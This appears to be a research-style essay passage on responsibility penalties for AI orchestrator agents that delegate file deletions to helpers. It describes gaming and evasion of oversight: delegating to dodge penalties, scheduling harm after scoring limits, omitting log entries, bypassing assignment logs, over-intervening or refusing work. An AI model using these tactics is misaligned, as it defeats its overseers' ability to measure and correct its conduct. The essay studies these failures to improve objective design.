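- An agent is actively responsible if its actions guarantee the outcome, whatever the other agents do.
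- It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome, given what the others did.
- It is contributively responsible if it belongs to a group whose actions guarantee the outcome, and the rest of the group's actions wouldn't have.

None of these three kinds of responsibility applies to an outcome that was bound to happen anyway. The third covers cases that the first two miss. If three men push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough, no one man guaranteed the fall or could have prevented it, but each is contributively responsible.

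An orchestrator that gives an order isn't actively responsible for the loss, meaning it didn't bring the loss about, since the helper might have read the order correctly. It is passively responsible, meaning it let the loss happen, since it could have withheld the order. So if an objective penalizes only active responsibility, an orchestrator can avoid the penalty by delegating anything that a helper might get right. With ten redundant helpers, a helper that deletes the folder is actively but not passively responsible, because the others would have deleted it anyway.

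Parker and colleagues then ask what an agent can know before it acts. An agent anticipates responsibility under a plan if it would be responsible in some possible starting situation, given some set of actions by the others. They prove that every agent has a plan that avoids anticipated active responsibility, in the sense where the agent knows that its actions guarantee the outcome. They also prove that if every agent follows a plan that can't make it passively responsible for missing a shared goal, the agents reach the goal whenever it is possible, even if they can't communicate.

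But such plans may not exist, or may be useless. Parker and colleagues' model has no probabilities, so a one-in-a-million chance of a misreading counts as much as a one-in-two chance. An orchestrator that must never risk passive responsibility for lost records can't order any deletion that a helper might get wrong. Parker and colleagues say it would be more intuitive to count only reasonably likely outcomes, but leave this to future work.

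In Parker and colleagues' model, refusing to act can also make an agent responsible for an unwanted outcome. In their example, two self-driving cars reach a junction. If both move at once, they collide, and each is passively responsible because it could have waited. A car that waits through every step avoids this but becomes actively responsible for never crossing. Similarly, an orchestrator that never gives the order is actively responsible for the disks staying full. They leave comparing several goals to later work, so their model can't determine which responsibility the orchestrator should accept.

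*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) defines a stronger, narrower version of passive responsibility, in which an agent is responsible only if another strategy would have been at least as good at preventing the outcome in every possible case, and better in some. Suppose the clean-up has to go ahead and the orchestrator can choose between two helpers, either of which may misread the order. It picks the first, which misreads the order, although the second would have read it correctly. The orchestrator is passively responsible in the weak sense but not in the strong sense, because in other cases only the second helper would have failed. But if the orchestrator could have told the first helper to list the folder's contents before deleting it, and this could only have made the records safer, then it is responsible in the strong sense too.

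This version still doesn't excuse the orchestrator for giving the order in the first place. Withholding the order is at least as good for the records in every case, so if only the records count, doing nothing is always the best choice. The checks can also take a long time to compute. For active responsibility, De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially (as 2 to the power of an exponential) with the length of the description of how the environment behaves.

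Mu, Najib and Oren (2025), in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest subtracting a multiple of a responsibility score from an agent's payoff. The score is a degree of active responsibility plus θ (theta) times a degree of passive responsibility. The choice of θ matters for delegation because, with θ = 0, the orchestrator is penalized for a helper's mistakes only if its order made them certain.

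In the paper's example, two agents try to catch a ball. They fail if both go for it and collide, or if neither goes for it. When the calculation considers only responsibility, the stable plan is for one agent to catch the ball and the other to leave it. Another calculation considers only payoffs, with the weight on responsibility set to 0. No worked example includes both payoffs and responsibility, so the paper doesn't show how large the weight must be before an agent gives up a payoff to avoid responsibility.

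### Whose probabilities

The degree of blame depends on probabilities, and taking them from the agent's own beliefs rewards ignorance. Using the true probabilities instead gives the agent a reason to learn more. Suppose again that one helper in ten misreads half of its orders and the rest never misread any, and that a free test shows which kind the orchestrator has. Without the test, the chance of a loss is 0.05 and the utility is 2.5. With the test, the orchestrator goes ahead with good helpers, for a utility of 3, and refuses bad ones, for a utility of 0. Its average utility is then 2.7, a gain of 0.2 from the test.

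In training, the designer can get the true probabilities without asking for anyone's beliefs. After each run, the training program subtracts 10 points if the orchestrator's plan caused a loss. With a helper that misreads 5% of its orders, the orchestrator gets 3 points in 95% of runs and −7 in the rest, which averages 2.5. The designer can therefore use the degree of responsibility, averaged over many runs, in place of the degree of blame.

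This fails for rare harms. If an order destroys the records once in 100,000 runs, then 10,000 runs will most likely include no loss, and the agent will learn to treat the order as safe. Someone then has to estimate the risk, perhaps from tests that make misreadings more common, and a standard of care is again needed to decide how thoroughly to look for such harms.

### The agent alone, or with those it directs

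The plan variable scores only the orchestrator's own choices, so it leaves out harm its helpers do when those choices make no difference. For example, if a sabotaged helper will wipe whichever of two folders the orchestrator leaves unlocked, the orchestrator has no reason to report that something is wrong with the helper.

A designer could instead treat the orchestrator and its helpers as one party and subtract points for whatever the group causes. The orchestrator would then lose points for what the sabotaged helper deleted, and would have a reason to look for such faults if it could do anything about them. But the designer would need a list of the group's members, which brings back Armstrong's question. A log of assignments partly answers it, because the group could include everyone who accepted a task from the orchestrator. However, an orchestrator could avoid an entry in that log by leaving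 notes in a shared file or persuading an employee to do the job.

A helper may also work for several orchestrators. If each orchestrator's objective counts everything the helper does, an orchestrator can lose points for a deletion that another one ordered. If each objective counts only the orchestrator's own tasks, someone has to decide which task the helper was doing, much as courts decide whether an employee acted within the scope of employment.

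Dividing the penalty among the members creates a different problem. Suppose a single helper misreads half its orders but would never misread one if it took care. The plan's degree of blame is 0.5, so the orchestrator's utility is 3 − 5 = −2 and it refuses to give the order. Under Mu and Najib's version of the Shapley value, the orchestrator and the helper each have a degree of 0.25. The orchestrator's utility is then 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and it gives the order. It would accept an expected loss of 5 points for a gain of 3 because the helper bears half of the penalty. Adding more necessary helpers would further reduce the orchestrator's share.

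A reasonable compromise is to score the orchestrator's whole plan at full weight and add a group score only for helpers that the orchestrator can instruct and halt. A program can at least check permissions to see whether the orchestrator can halt a helper.

### How far downstream to count

An order can have effects long after the deletion. For example, the freed space may let another team install software that leaks customer data a year later. If the leak wouldn't have happened without the space, the order is a cause of it with degree of responsibility 1. The orchestrator's degree of blame is far lower, because it had little reason to expect the leak. Weighting by probability therefore partly serves as a cut-off for distant effects, provided the agent estimates the probabilities honestly.

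Mu and Najib count an outcome only if it happens within a fixed number of steps. This keeps the calculation manageable but gives an agent a reason to delay harm until after the limit. If the limit is a week, an orchestrator could have a helper schedule a risky deletion for the eighth day. A designer could instead count only a short list of serious harms, such as losing customer records, with no time limit.

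In law, someone else's deliberate act can break the causal chain. Using that rule here would be dangerous because it would excuse an orchestrator whenever a helper chose to do damage, which is the case the designer most wants to cover. The rule makes more sense for outsiders, such as a thief who uses the freed space to store stolen files, but the designer then has to separate outsiders from helpers.

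The description of the harm matters as well as the distance. Widening the outcome can lower an agent's degree of responsibility even when the wider outcome is avoidable, contrary to a claim by Mu and Najib. Suppose an order is certain to delete the records, while without it the records would be safe but the storage service would be offline tonight with probability 0.3. The degree is 1 − 0 = 1 for "the records are deleted" and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for "the records are deleted or offline". An objective that defines harms vaguely can therefore penalize an agent less for the worst of them.

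### Failing to stop a helper

Suppose the orchestrator can watch the helper work and would catch half of its misreadings in time, but watching lowers the orchestrator's utility by 0.1. If it gives the order without watching, its utility is 2.5. If it watches, the chance of a loss falls to 0.025 and its utility is 3 − 0.1 − 0.25 = 2.65. So it watches, even though its objective has no separate penalty for failing to intervene. The plan variable covers supervision because everything the helper does follows from the orchestrator's order.

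The same reasoning applies to an orchestrator that gives up its power to intervene. If an objective penalized the orchestrator only for failures it could have prevented when they happened, it could avoid the penalty by first giving up its permission to halt the helper. If the objective scores the whole plan, that choice is part of the plan and the resulting losses count.

A penalty for failing to intervene adds something new for helpers that somebody else started, but it also encourages too much intervention. Suppose an agent sees an unfamiliar deletion and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will destroy customer records. The agent loses 0.1 points if it halts the deletion and an expected 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 points if it lets it run, so it halts the deletion. In 95% of such cases it stops somebody's legitimate work, and its objective doesn't count that harm. If a hundred agents have permission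 to halt deletions and all reason this way, very few deletions will go through.

The designer could include the harm from interrupted work in the objective, though that harm is hard to estimate, or limit the penalty to agents with a duty to monitor. Du and Chen's registered duties would work for the second option. Without either change, the agent again has a reason to block the employee who is erasing a customer's data at the customer's request.

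### What a learned causal model gets wrong

We wrote the equations in the storage examples ourselves. A real agent would need equations learned mostly from records of past work, which may be misleading. If full disks lead both to clean-up orders and to storage faults, losses will be more common after orders even if the orders are harmless. And if careful orchestrators give most of the risky orders, those orders will look safer than they are. Running the same job with and without the order on a copy of the disks would separate the order's effect from these other influences.

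The model also has to predict what the helpers would have done under different orders. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) notes that attributing passive responsibility requires full knowledge of every agent's strategy. This is a strong requirement, particularly when some of the agents are people, because an engineer can rerun a software helper with different orders but can't do the same with an employee who has already read the original ones.

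An agent that chooses plans by their predicted scores will make these errors worse. Suppose it considers a hundred plans, each with a 40% chance of losing the records, but its model wrongly estimates a 5% chance for one of them. The other 99 plans have a utility of −1.0, and the misjudged plan appears to have a utility of 2.5. The agent picks that plan every time, so an error in 1% of the estimates affects every decision. A more capable agent could consider more plans and would find more of these errors.

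The agent could also have encouraged the error. If the model learns from a log and the orchestrator decides what goes into it, the orchestrator can lower its own responsibility in every later calculation by leaving out the message that led to a deletion. So the orchestrator shouldn't maintain the model that scores it. An independent recorder would help, and so would trials in which engineers cancel randomly chosen orders and compare the results with the model's predictions.

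### Counterfactual harm and path-specific objectives

Two proposals from 2022 also put causal calculations into an agent's objective. Richens et al. define counterfactual harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, and counting only the ways the act left someone worse off. Like the degree of responsibility, this measure covers all the act's downstream effects and doesn't need a definition of helpers.

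Suppose a failing disk has a 5% chance of destroying the records tonight. Under one plan, the orchestrator leaves the disk alone. Under another, it orders a clean-up that takes the disk out of use, but the helper has a separate 5% chance of deleting the records. An objective that penalizes any loss treats the plans alike, because the chance of a loss is 5% either way. If the default is to do nothing, the first plan's expected harm is 0. The second plan's is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, because deleting the records counts as harm only if they would otherwise have survived the night. Under the original formula, the order's degree of blame is 0.05, because a deletion counts even on a night when the disk would have failed.

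The gap is larger when many agents do the same harm. If a hundred orchestrators each order the deletion of one shared folder, each order does no counterfactual harm, because the folder would have been deleted anyway. Each orchestrator's degree of responsibility is 1/100. With λ = 10, the penalty is 0 for counterfactual harm and 0.1 for degree of responsibility, so neither would outweigh a reward of 3. The responsibility penalty would exceed the reward if λ were above 300, but the counterfactual harm penalty would stay at 0 for any λ. Counterfactual harm also depends heavily on the default. If the default is what another careless agent would have done in the orchestrator's place, almost nothing counts as harm.

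Path-specific objectives, from Farquhar and co-authors, count an act's effects only along causal paths that the designer selects. Suppose deleting the records would free enough space to earn the orchestrator 2 extra points, for a total of 5. The designer can exclude the path from the order through the records to the free space, and calculate the reward as if the records had not been deleted. The orchestrator then earns 3 points whether or not the records are deleted, so it has nothing to gain by deleting them.

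But the agent also loses no points if the records are destroyed, so a careless order to ten helpers, with a 40% chance of destroying them, still earns 3. Under the penalty on blame, the careless order earns 3.8 on average, because it has a 40% chance of 2 extra points, but it scores 3.8 − 4 = −0.2 after the penalty. Deliberate deletion scores 5 − 10 = −5. Unlike the path-specific method, which only removes a motive for doing harm, the penalty gives the agent a motive to avoid it. The path-specific method seems better suited to things whose value nobody can measure, such as a user's political opinions, where a designer may want the agent to have no stake. The penalty makes more sense for customer records, which have a fairly clear value. A designer could also use both.

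The original faulty objective is accidentally path-specific because it penalizes the path from the orchestrator's own commands to the loss but omits the path through the helpers. Choosing paths by hand risks repeating this mistake, whereas using a plan variable includes every path in the model.

### Testing a responsibility penalty

Mu and Najib support their utility function with proofs and the two-car example. They suggest combining responsibility with rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error, but leave this to future work. Parker and colleagues outline how existing planning software could check for responsibility, but leave a full implementation to later work. Neither group trained an agent, so their results don't show whether a learning agent would become more careful or only better at lowering its responsibility score.

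An experiment could distinguish the two by training the same orchestrator on the same clean-up jobs under several objectives. One would penalize only its own deletions, one would penalize any loss, and the others would use the scores discussed above. Counting lost records wouldn't be enough, because an orchestrator can also avoid losses by refusing work. The experimenters would also need to count the jobs it finishes, the redundant commands it sends, the steps it adds for extra helpers and the deletions it schedules for after the scoring period. If the calculations above are right, the largest-single-score objective would produce more redundant commands and the Shapley objective more helpers. Under the plan variable, neither should rise unless the agent finds a path that the model leaves out.
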